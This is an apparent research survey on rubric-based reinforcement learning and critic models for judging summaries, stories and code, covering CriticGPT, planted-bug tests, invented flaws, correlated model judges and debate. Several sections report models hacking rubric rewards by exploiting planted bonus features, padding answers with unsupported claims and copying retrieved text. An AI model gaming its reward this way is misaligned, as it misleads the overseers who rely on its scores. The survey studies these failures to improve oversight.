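Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B to check whether its answers met the grading criteria. A panel of three stronger models then rechecked the answers. With GPT-4o-mini, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. Early in training, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met, and by the end it rejected 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

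In about a third of the mistakes, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement, such as giving one of two facts. In another third, it treated something the answer only implied as if the answer had stated it, as a reader might with the water damage. In the rest, it accepted a related point in place of the required one.

A better judge didn't make up for what the rubric left out. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while similar judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63 and factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00. Answers nearly tripled in length. Higher scores on the inclusion criteria were associated with more false claims but not with a higher proportion of them, so the model seems to have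 added errors mainly by saying more.

This result is weakened by how the answers were judged. The judges without a rubric were instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter accurate answer, which favours the original model. The panel also isn't much closer to human experts than the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, is. On a measure that averages performance on passes and fails, the panel's consensus scored 80.5 against experts' labels of medical answers, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. Some of the credits that the panel rejected may therefore have been deserved.

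Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this uncertainty by planting a known bias in the reward. They gave a small model bonus points for a pointless feature, such as certain words or praise for its own answer. In six of eight set-ups, the model learned to exploit the bonus, after 68 to 478 training steps. The exploitation tended to start sooner when the feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones. This is worrying for summaries, because fluent, detailed ones may contain more of what graders want but also more claims that the source doesn't support.

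### Rubrics that change during training

A fixed rubric also becomes less useful as a model learns to satisfy it, because a criterion that every answer meets can't be used to tell better answers from worse ones. *RARE* (2026) replaces such criteria with new ones based on differences between the model's current answers.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in *DR Tulu* to train a model that searches the web and writes research reports. At each step, another model compares several of these reports and writes new criteria, including negative ones that penalize tricks found in the reports. One such trick is copying retrieved text word for word, which makes the citations look more precise. This training raised the average score on four tests from 53.9 to 65.6. Model judges scored the tests using rubrics that people had written or checked.

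*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also changes how the reward system scores and combines its criteria. On creative writing and roleplay, the paper reports less reward hacking and gains of 2.1 and 4.8 points over the original model, again as scored by model judges.

Researchers can also use expert writing to tune a rubric. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), standard judges preferred model-written sections of academic papers to expert-written ones in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. Rubrics tuned on expert-written sections reversed this preference on new papers. This is an improvement only if the experts' sections were better, which the researchers assumed.

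Human checks of rubric training are less common. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), people preferred the trained model's answer in 50.7% of comparisons and the original model's in 8.7%. The test was small, and the annotators weren't experts. They also judged which answer they preferred overall, and unsupported details can make an answer more appealing if nobody checks them.

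### Training a critic with the writer

A score doesn't identify what needs fixing, so some researchers also train a critic. In Kim, Khalifa and colleagues' *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (August 2026), the critic writes four critiques of the same draft, and the writer revises it once for each. A judge, GPT-OSS-120B, then rates each critique by whether it targets a real weakness, whether the writer follows it, and whether that part of the text improves. The critic learns from these ratings. The writer then learns to prefer revisions that are better than their first drafts, and the cycle runs three times.

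The writer and critic were both versions of Qwen3-8B. On WritingBench, a test of writing tasks, the writer's score rose from 72.3 to 76.0 with a critic trained once, and to 76.7 when the writer and critic were trained in turn. With the much larger GPT-OSS-120B as an untrained critic, the score was 75.4. The content of the critiques mattered, because before the writer was trained, revising a text gained 2.8 points with a critique of that text but only 0.6 with a critique of a different one.

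Model judges gave these scores, but Kim and colleagues also had three students compare answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote them. By majority vote, the students preferred the writer trained alternately with its critic on 36 prompts and the writer whose critic was trained once on 5, with 8 ties.

There is less evidence about hallucination. In research reports, the share of reference points that the writer contradicted fell from 1.15% to 1.03%, as counted by a model. Variation between runs could explain a change of that size. The measure also misses invented claims that don't contradict any reference point. People clearly liked the writing more, but they weren't checking it for unsupported claims.

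### When training should reduce hallucination

Feedback training should reduce hallucination when the grader checks claims against the source and deducts more for an unsupported claim than it awards for a supported one. Chen and colleagues' results and *MedAgent-R1* are consistent with this. Training should increase hallucination when the reward depends mainly on completeness or a general impression and the grader deducts little for errors.

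Length should also matter. A grader can check a three-sentence summary of the Harwick item against the whole text in a minute, so d should be high. Few graders can check a summary of a novel against the whole book that quickly, so the same reward could favour unsupported details. The problem is likely to be worse still for long stories, because graders want invention in them and may miss contradictions between distant chapters.

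A developer could estimate d and f by testing graders on planted errors, then set L to match. Wen and colleagues' results suggest repeating the test during training with errors from the current model, because graders may miss more of these than of the errors they saw at the start.

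## What critic models find and what they invent

When graders miss an error, a critic model can help by pointing to a specific problem that they can check. But if the critic invents a flaw and the graders believe it, they will mark down good work. Two OpenAI studies, from 2022 and 2024, showed how to train critics and tried to measure both effects.

### Training a critic on summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, worked with summaries that cover one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They first trained a model to imitate human-written summaries. People then critiqued the model's summaries, and the researchers trained a new model to imitate those critiques as well. In later rounds, people judged whether the model's own critiques were helpful, and the researchers trained the model to predict those judgments. The same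 model could then write a summary, estimate the chance that a summary had a flaw, describe a flaw, and estimate whether people would find the description helpful.

In one example, the narrator describes a quiet king who never gives orders and does every job himself. In the last line, the narrator thanks "king Steve. Minecraft Steve." The original summary describes the setting as a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game, and the revised summary adds Minecraft. A grader who skimmed the ending could easily have passed the original summary.

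To test whether critiques help, the researchers asked graders to list every flaw they could find in summaries of passages of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. Some graders worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The assisted graders listed about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. They found flaws in 78% of the summaries written by the model, compared with 54% for graders working alone. Their average rating for these summaries was 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6 from the unassisted graders.

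Graders might accept wrong complaints, so a longer list of flaws isn't necessarily better. The researchers therefore had people write misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-spot flaw, and record what it was. The same people later checked the graders' lists.

| | Graders alone | Graders with critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |
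| Valid flaws reported per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The critiques helped, though more than half of the planted flaws still went unnoticed. Dividing the last row by the one above gives about 0.85 reported flaws per summary without critiques and 1.35 with them. The share of complaints that were valid hardly changed, so invalid complaints rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

Most of the additional flaws were minor, and most were about missing information, as in the Minecraft example. Graders also found more inaccuracies, but the increase was modest. The experiment is therefore better evidence that critics help people notice omissions than that they help with hallucinations.

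Saunders and colleagues found little sign that a critique is easier to judge than the work it describes, though the case for critics assumes it is. When people compared two critiques, they agreed about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared two summaries. The researchers also concede that a misleading critique of a good summary can look just like a good critique of a bad one.

### Critics that have to find fault

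When asked for a critique, Saunders and colleagues' model criticised any summary, even a perfect one. In its training examples, a critique always followed the answer "Yes" to a question about whether the summary had any flaws. To get a critique, the researchers supplied the "Yes" themselves, and the model continued from there. They could filter the results by asking for a critique only when the model estimated that a flaw was likely, and by discarding critiques it rated as unhelpful.

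Some recent methods still require a model to find flaws. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), which aims to reduce hallucination in industrial uses, has a model write a draft, identify exactly three flaws and revise it to address all three. The fixed number stops the model from replying that the draft is fine. But if a draft about the Harwick library has only one error, at least two of the three complaints must be repetitive, trivial or invented, and the model still has to revise the draft to address them.

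### Detecting a flaw without describing it

A model might give a summary a low score but fail to describe what is wrong with it. To look for this, Saunders and colleagues had the model write two answers to each request and chose between them in two ways. In the first, they took the answer that the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, the model criticised both answers, people judged the critiques, and the researchers took the answer with the less serious valid flaw. If the model's ratings lead to better choices, they must reflect something its critiques leave out.

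They ran the same comparison on artificial tasks in which software could check both the answers and the critiques.

| Task | What a critique has to identify | Which led to better choices |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising one aspect of a text | Any flaw | The model's ratings |
| 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with a list of conditions to satisfy | A condition the answer breaks | The model's ratings |
| Adding two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | The critiques |
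| RACE, multiple-choice questions about a passage | A wrong choice and the right one | The critiques |

On summaries, ratings kept their advantage over critiques as models got larger. Ratings also did better on 3-SAT, where every critique is either right or wrong, so the lack of an answer key may not explain the gap on summaries. The test favors critiques in one way, because someone checks each one and a bad guess does no harm. That may partly explain the results on addition and RACE, although the researchers expected the effect to be small for large models.

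The summary result also doesn't prove that the model had detected specific flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it may have recognised the style of writers whose summaries often contained errors. A low rating would then probably be correct even if the model had found no particular flaw to describe.

A later OpenAI study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), gives another reason for doubt. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained models to detect whether someone had planted a bug in a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest detector was most confidently wrong, their critic still described the planted bug about 54% of the time. A detector's score is therefore not an upper limit on what a critic can find, so comparing the two is a poor way to measure how much a critic leaves out.

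More recent work trains models to describe flaws as a separate skill. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains a critic in two stages. In one example, after the first stage, the critic detects an error but its advice leads to another wrong answer. After the second stage, its advice leads to the right answer. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) rewards a model for accurately critiquing its own mathematics. The share of faulty steps the model caught rose from 31.6% to 57.3%, according to labels from GPT-5-mini.

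These methods depend on answers that someone can mark right or wrong. For example, *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a critique for training only if the revised answer is correct, a test that can't be applied to a revised story.

### Planting bugs for CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues wanted a method that would work without reference answers, though they developed it on computer code. Their critic, CriticGPT, is a version of GPT-4 that reviews code written by ChatGPT. Most of its training data came from contractors who deliberately added bugs to that code.

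A contractor inserted a subtle bug and wrote the comment that a good reviewer would make about it. The contractor also ran an existing critic on the code to check that the critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. This rule wasn't strictly enforced, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the broken code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own comments. The form asked for ratings from 1 to 7 on several points:

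- whether the critique mentioned the planted bug
- whether it missed any other serious problem
- whether it contained a nitpick
- whether it contained an invented problem
- how concise it was
- how good it was compared with the others.

A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to score well on it.

Critiques are hard to compare without a planted bug. A contractor might prefer the better-written critique, overlook what both critiques missed, or be unable to tell whether an obscure complaint was true. A known bug gives contractors at least one definite thing to check. They agreed much more about whether a critique mentioned the planted bug than about whether it was complete or contained nitpicks. They also agreed more about which of two critiques was better when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained only on unaltered code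 did much worse in automated tests, and the researchers suspect that disagreement between contractors had weakened the reward model.

However, a planted bug only helps measure recall. A contractor can use it to check whether the critic found that bug, but not whether the other problems the critic reported are real.

In one published sample, the task was to write a function that opens files only if they are in the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked that the file's path began with those characters, and CriticGPT correctly flagged that files in a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would also pass. It also listed as a problem that the function could open files only for reading, although the request didn't mention writing to them. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated the other issues in this code. In another sample, at least one of the reported bugs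 doesn't exist.

Still, CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than the contractors who reviewed the code, even though they had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example. Raters preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, but only 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. Before the researchers added the search described below, CriticGPT had also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. The choice of errors to plant therefore affects which errors a critic reports.

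### Longer critiques and more invented bugs

McAleese and colleagues added a search that lets them choose how thorough a critique should be. The program forces CriticGPT to begin a comment by inserting the symbols that open a quotation from the code. It generates four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and forces another comment on each. After four rounds it has 28 critiques of different lengths, and it picks the one with the highest value of

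reward score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and quotes two passages, while another scores 1.4 and quotes five. With a length bonus of 0.1 per quoted passage, the totals are 2.2 and 1.9, so the shorter critique wins. Raising the bonus to 0.3 changes the totals to 2.6 and 2.9, so the longer one wins.

Longer critiques were more likely to catch a given bug, but they also contained more nitpicks and invented bugs. Models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones. The length bonus lets a developer choose a point along this trade-off, but McAleese and colleagues don't know which point is best for training. Training improved the trade-off, as CriticGPT without the search had better precision and recall on naturally occurring bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

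In one condition, contractors received CriticGPT's critique as a first draft and could edit it. They often deleted comments and less often added them. The resulting reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own, with fewer nitpicks and invented bugs. But they still had more of both than reviews by contractors working alone, so the contractors didn't remove everything CriticGPT had made up.

Even a useful list of flaws may not lead to better decisions. In a separate test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running the code. Critiques from an early critic made no significant difference. The researchers suspect the critic couldn't spot the bugs, because they generated many solutions to find suitable pairs but only one critique per solution.

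### A second look at "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first reviewer had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer checked the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the second reviewer judged that the critique had identified a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second reviewers without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

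The 24% covers only the answers that CriticGPT flagged, while the 6% comes from a separate check that didn't select answers this way, so the difference doesn't mean that critiques made reviewers four times as good at finding errors. If CriticGPT flagged half of all the answers, reviewers would have found serious problems in 12% of the total. If it flagged a quarter, the figure would be 6%, the same as without critiques.

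There were also no planted errors to check the critiques against, so reviewers may have penalised some good answers because of mistaken critiques. Still, the result suggests that a critic trained mostly on broken code can find real problems in other kinds of writing.

### Planting errors in a summary

The method transfers fairly easily to summaries. A researcher could change "six weeks" to "six months" in the Harwick summary, write a critique that points out the error, and ask graders which of several critiques mentions it. Saunders and colleagues already ran this kind of test with their misleading summaries.

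But researchers can plant only errors that everyone accepts as errors. If someone adds the sentence about water damage in the reading room, graders will disagree about whether a critic should flag it. A critic trained on planted errors would therefore get no clear guidance on grey-zone claims. It might fail to flag them, as CriticGPT failed to flag types of bug that were rare in its training, or it might flag every inference as a mistake.

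Planted errors can also be too easy to spot. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a model to insert contradictions into scientific papers. People who checked 50 of the contradictions judged that 34% didn't fit smoothly with the neighbouring sentences. Every review system tested did worse on real mistakes than on planted ones, so tests with planted errors probably overstate how many real errors a critic finds.

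No recent study seems to have counted the flaws that models invent when they critique summaries. The closest evidence is a test on VeriGray, in which about a quarter of the sentences that GPT-5 flagged as unfaithful were actually faithful. But GPT-5 was only labelling sentences rather than writing critiques, and the researchers had removed the ambiguous sentences.

### Planting flaws in a story

Stories are more difficult because a deliberate change may not make them worse. *Help Me Write a Story* (Rashkin, Clark and colleagues, 2025) altered 326 very short stories by translating them into German and back ten times, swapping two neighbouring sentences, or deleting a sentence. Eight models then gave feedback on the originals and the altered versions, and three people rated each of 1,920 pieces of feedback. The scores run from 0 to 1.

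| | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Following the suggestions would improve the story | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| They would fix its biggest problem | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| They would fix the planted flaw | 0.59 | 0.50 |

These old models made mostly reasonable suggestions but often missed the planted flaw. Across all eight models, feedback averaged 0.58 for fixing the damage from repeated translation but only about 0.37 for fixing a deleted or swapped sentence. Some of these misses may not reflect a weakness in the critic, since a story can lose a sentence without a noticeable gap, whereas a contractor can usually demonstrate that a bug planted in code breaks something.

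It's even harder to tell whether a critic has invented a flaw in a story. Counting its complaints about a flawless story would work only if people agreed that the story was flawless. In every prompt, Rashkin and colleagues told the models to reply that the text was perfect if they saw no problems. When a model did so, graders barely agreed on whether it was right, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15. A complaint about an unaltered story can therefore be legitimate, and the researchers didn't count such complaints as errors.

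The models showed signs of criticising too readily. Their suggestions for unaltered stories were less useful than those for altered ones, scoring 0.63 compared with 0.67 to 0.77. People who wrote their own feedback were more likely than the models to find nothing wrong. The models more often commented on style or suggested adding or removing material. The least useful suggestions came from a prompt that challenged the model to find the one problem in the text, which nearly forces it to criticise.

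Contradictions are easier to verify than general weaknesses, so plot holes are the most promising flaws to plant. But a critic can still invent them. *Finding Flawed Fictions* reports that models miscounted surviving characters, misjudged how much time had passed, and treated ordinary fairy-tale magic as illogical. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported a contradiction in a story where a character refuses to try on any suit more than once and then tries on several different suits. People rarely made such mistakes and had higher precision than the best models, but their recall was lower, mostly because they overlooked details.

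More reasoning didn't reliably help. On the long stories, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 46% for locating plot holes with low reasoning effort and 7% with high effort. A model gets full credit for reporting no plot hole in an unaltered story. Of the 200 stories, 103 were unaltered, so o3-mini can have gotten at most 15 of those right at high effort. It apparently reported plot holes in most of the rest, although some of its answers may have run into a length limit.

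Requiring approval from another copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for each reported plot hole helped more. It raised the score on long stories from 35% to 50%, which is still no better than always answering "no error".

### When useful feedback rests on an invented flaw

In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) trained small models to write feedback without needing planted flaws. The feedback was meant to address a story's main weakness, be specific to the story, and improve it if followed. Three reward models, trained on the ratings that Rashkin and colleagues had collected, scored the feedback on these points, but none directly measured whether the reported flaw existed.

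In one of their examples, a five-sentence story, a couple find a stray dog, advertise for its owner, never find one, and keep the dog. Feedback from an untrained model included the criticism that it was unclear why they would post an advertisement if they were going to keep the dog. The criticism is specific, and adding a line about the couple's motives might do no harm, but the flaw is invented, because the story already shows that they keep the dog only after failing to find its owner.

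Five people with writing or editing experience rated the overall quality of 600 pieces of feedback from 1 to 5.

| | Rated 1 | Rated 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B after training | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B before training | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.7% | 19.2% |

Stahl and colleagues take the low figures in the first row as a sign that completely wrong suggestions are rare, though they accept that this is no substitute for checking. The figures are weak evidence, because a rater may give a respectable score to helpful advice that starts from a false complaint. The raters also agreed only modestly, with an alpha of 0.31. They most liked the version trained only to give advice that would improve the story. Such training could make critics more helpful without making them more accurate about what is wrong.

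### Invented flaws in reviews of scientific papers

The best recent count of invented flaws comes from reviews of scientific papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from slightly wrong numbers to citations that reversed another paper's conclusion. Twelve AI reviewers read the altered copies and the originals.

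The table shows the share of planted errors that three of the reviewers found and the share of their complaints about the original papers that were clearly false. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, combines several models with programs that check calculations, and it looks up cited papers.

| | Astrophysics: errors found | Astrophysics: false complaints | Machine learning: errors found | Machine learning: false complaints |
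|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 61% | 9% | 64% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 61% | 3% | 81% | 13% |
| Skepthical | 71% | 3% | 77% | 4% |

These figures suggest that a model can find more errors without inventing more. On astrophysics papers, the detailed prompt lowered GPT-5.5's share of false complaints without reducing the number of errors it found. On machine-learning papers, the share rose only because total complaints fell proportionally more (from 131 to 69) than false ones (from 12 to 9). Claude Opus 4.7 better fits the older pattern, in which models that find more errors also invent more. With the detailed prompt, it found 53% of the errors in astrophysics papers instead of 37%, and its share of false complaints rose from 1% to 5%.

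Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. Among the stronger systems, 30% of mathematical complaints about astrophysics papers and 67% of those about machine-learning papers were false, compared with 3% of complaints about general issues. Models may be worse at criticising mathematics, but a precise complaint about an equation is also easier to disprove than a vague one about a paper's methods. Part of Skepthical judged the mathematical complaints, which may have biased the results in its favour.

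The low overall rates also leave out the complaints that matter most for tasks without a clear right answer. GPT-4.1 discarded tentative complaints and those open to interpretation before the judging began. Zubeldia and colleagues then counted ambiguous cases separately, and they didn't assess opinions about a paper's novelty or importance. Models also made most of the final judgments. A false-complaint rate of 3% for definite errors in a paper is therefore weak evidence about the rate for complaints about a story's pacing.

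Human reviewers invent flaws too. *HalluPeer* (2026) ran a hallucination detector on 13,803 human-written reviews from a major AI conference and inspected 200 of the passages it flagged. Some contained invented claims about the paper under review, but others were false alarms in which the reviewer was quoting an exaggerated claim from the paper itself. Because the study inspected only flagged passages, it can't establish how often human reviewers invent flaws or whether models do so more often.

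## How far to trust a model's critique

A critic model that rarely flags sound work can still be wrong about most of what it flags, because most work is sound. A hypothetical batch of 100 summary sentences might contain 6 that are plainly wrong, 9 that make grey-zone claims and 85 that are sound.

| | Sentences | Share the critic flags | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 6 | 80% | 4.8 |
| Grey-zone | 9 | 50% | 4.5 |
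| Sound | 85 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Total | 100 | | 17.8 |

Only 4.8 of the 17.8 flags, or 27%, point to real errors. If grey-zone claims count as errors too, the figure is 52%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change | Flags | Real errors | Real errors or grey-zone claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 27% | 52% |
| Critic catches every error | 19.0 | 32% | 55% |
| Critic flags 2% of sound sentences | 11.0 | 44% | 85% |
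| Critic flags 20% of sound sentences | 26.3 | 18% | 35% |
| 20 sentences are wrong and 71 sound | 27.6 | 58% | 74% |
| 1 sentence is wrong and 90 sound | 14.3 | 6% | 37% |

Catching every error barely raises a critic's precision, the share of its flags that are real errors. Precision depends much more on the false-alarm rate and the share of sentences that are wrong. The same critic's flags therefore deserve less trust on a strong model's summaries than on a weak model's, because fewer of the sentences are wrong. Even if the critic never flagged a sound sentence, only 52% of its flags would be real errors, because the rest would concern disputed claims in the grey zone.

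A false-alarm rate of 10% may be too pessimistic. Ding and colleagues' results imply that GPT-5 flagged about 5% of faithful sentences, though they had removed the ambiguous ones.

An automatic checker that rarely raises false alarms can still be wrong about half the errors it reports in stories. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* describes a small test in which a checker reported eight errors in 36 stories. Human readers confirmed four of them and found one that the checker had missed. The test covers 19 types of error, so the checker had 684 chances to report one, and it raised a false alarm in four of them, or about 0.6%.

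### Complaints that nobody can settle

A critic might object that the Harwick item never mentions water reaching the reading room. This is true, but nobody can confirm that the summary is wrong, because the damage is a defensible inference.

Evaluators sometimes exclude unsettled complaints. In the invented batch, that would make the critic's precision 36% (4.8 of 13.3 complaints). The same 17.8 complaints can therefore give a precision of 27%, 36% or 52%, depending on how evaluators treat the unsettled ones.

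Training could make this worse. If it penalizes a critic only for complaints that people prove wrong, the critic can learn to fill its critiques with debatable ones. No study seems to have tested this. A partial remedy is to have the critic separate claims the source contradicts from claims the source doesn't state but a reader might infer. An editor can then apply whatever rule the summary needs.

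### When several critics agree

A second critic might help confirm a flag. If two critics like the one above judged independently, they would both flag 64% of the wrong sentences, 25% of the grey-zone ones and 1% of the sound ones. Real errors would then make up 55% of the sentences they both flagged.

But critics tend to make the same mistakes. If each flags a type of sentence with probability p, and their decisions have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both flag it is

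p² + ρp(1 − p)

With ρ at 0.56, real errors make up only 34% of the shared flags, barely more than the 27% for a single critic.

The 0.56 comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers. The three models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

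n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For these three judges it gives 1.4. Small open models shared few errors with the leading ones, so adding five of them to six leading models raised the figure from 1.9 to 3.8. But despite its greater independence, the enlarged panel was less accurate than the original three judges. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for theirs.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on a task closer to checking summaries. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair. Together, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they differed from the human majority 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent.

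When all nine panel members were wrong, about half of their mistakes were false reports of a contradiction. A panel of critics with this bias could unanimously reject a grey-zone claim. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" were defensible readings. But on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes.

Polling one model repeatedly adds even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 in juries of only Qwen3 judges. Changing the type of judge may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), ordinary language models and models built for making decisions agreed with each other more than with human labels. A second check is more useful if it relies on different evidence. For example, a program can compare every number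 in a summary with the source.

### Checking a critique or deferring to it

A critique also does little good if the grader accepts or dismisses it without checking. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when model judges check critiques. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid.

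In each debate, a strong model proposed an answer and argued for it. Another copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The comparison condition had no critic. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

| Debater and judge | Critic endorsed a wrong answer | Critic objected to a right answer | Share of objections that were correct | Change in judge's score, in points |
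|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 8.3% | 0.8% | 97% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, puzzles | 20.2% | 1.7% | 92% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | 7.2% | 3.5% | 85% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, code | 17.3% | 3.0% | 83% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 13.0% | 10.7% | 67% | −0.2 |

The first two columns of figures are shares of all answers. Every critic endorsed wrong answers more often than it objected to right ones. The critic helped the judge in three of the five pairings, although the larger Qwen pair's gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

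The objections were reliable partly because 26% to 40% of the answers were wrong. If the larger Qwen critic kept the same error rates on a batch with only 6% wrong answers and no grey zone, about half of its objections would be correct.

In the two pairings that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked less. The gpt-oss judge did its own work in 82% of its correct verdicts when it heard only from the proposer, but in 31% in debates. In the three successful pairings, the figure was at least 91% in debates. These percentages are based on labels from Claude Opus, which the researchers hadn't yet compared with human labels.

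A judge that really checks does work the debaters haven't done for it, such as working out the rule again or inventing a new test. In one problem, a program had to build a tree with a given total, but it accepted totals too small for any tree. The judge at first approved the program after rerunning the problem's examples. When the critic pointed out the true minimum in the debate, the judge derived that minimum itself, tried a new input and rejected the program.

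A judge can defer to the debaters by repeating a claim as though that verified it, or by running only the tests already in the debate. A judge can also dismiss a critique without checking it. In one debate, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when the input was zero. The gpt-oss judge incorrectly replied that the program had a special case for zero, and reported 99% confidence.

Letting the debaters reply to each other added almost no benefit beyond the first critique. One critic skipped a line when tracing a correct program, then repeated the mistake after the proposer pointed it out. Asking a critic to defend its complaint is therefore a poor way to test whether the complaint is right.

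The researchers leave open whether the results apply to tasks without checkable answers. The conditions for success probably do, since a critique can't help if the critic finds no more than the judge does or if the judge doesn't check it. The error rates are less likely to carry over. False objections were rarer on the puzzles than on code, perhaps because a judge can check a rule against the example grids, while a wrong account of a program can sound plausible to a judge that doesn't run it. The comparison is loose because different models did the two tasks. Still, complaints about a story's pacing are even harder to test than claims about code, so invented ones may be more common. A complaint about a date in a short summary is more like the puzzles, because a judge can check the date against the source.

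### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A critic can correctly flag an error but misdescribe it. Suppose it flags the "six months" sentence but wrongly says "the item doesn't mention repairs". A test that counts flags would give the critic full credit, but a writer who followed the critique would delete the sentence instead of correcting it.

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, found this problem in mathematics. They trained critics to imitate about 10,000 critiques from a stronger model, then tested them on answers to problems from AIME 2025, a hard competition. One critic's verdicts were 80.6% accurate, compared with 51.8% for the same model before training. But when a model revised its answers using the trained critic's feedback, its success rate rose only from 14.4% to 15.0%. Tang and colleagues found that the critics often reached correct verdicts through flawed or superficial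 reasoning, and gave vague advice.

The 80.6% accuracy is also less impressive than it looks. A critic that called every answer wrong would have been about 86% accurate if the test included the usual share of correct answers.

Tang and colleagues then rewarded the critic for correct verdicts, which raised the success rate after revision to 18.5%. When they also rewarded it for advice that led to right answers, the rate rose to 21.2%. The second reward requires an answer key, but for summaries a developer could plant an error in the summary and reward the critic only if the revision restores the original fact.

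### Whether revising after a critique helps

*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest recent test on summaries. A small Llama model turned hospital notes into instructions for patients going home. It then revised the instructions using either its own critique or the output of a separate detector that flagged unsupported content. Clinicians counted the hallucinations without knowing which system produced each text.

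| | All hallucinations | Contradictions | Unsupported medications | Relevance, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 29 | 8 | 1 | 3.23 |
| Self-critique | 31 | 2 | 6 | 4.20 |
| Detector based on medical terms (MedCAT) | 25 | 1 | 3 | 4.13 |
| Detector based on a list of error types (MedAlign) | 22 | 5 | 1 | 3.95 |

Self-critique removed most of the contradictions but added other unsupported details. The clinicians found the result more relevant. The detectors did better, probably because they flagged the content for the model to fix. The counts are small, so the difference between 29 and 31 means little.

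In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models score a summary and revise it only if it fell below 4 out of 5 on at least one criterion. Average scores barely changed. Poor summaries improved a lot, with accuracy scores up by as much as a third, though summaries picked for their low scores tend to score higher when rated again, even without revision. In blind comparisons, people preferred the revision for coverage 97% of the time, for accuracy 62% and for clarity 46%. Their overall preference of 89% therefore reflects added information more than corrected errors.

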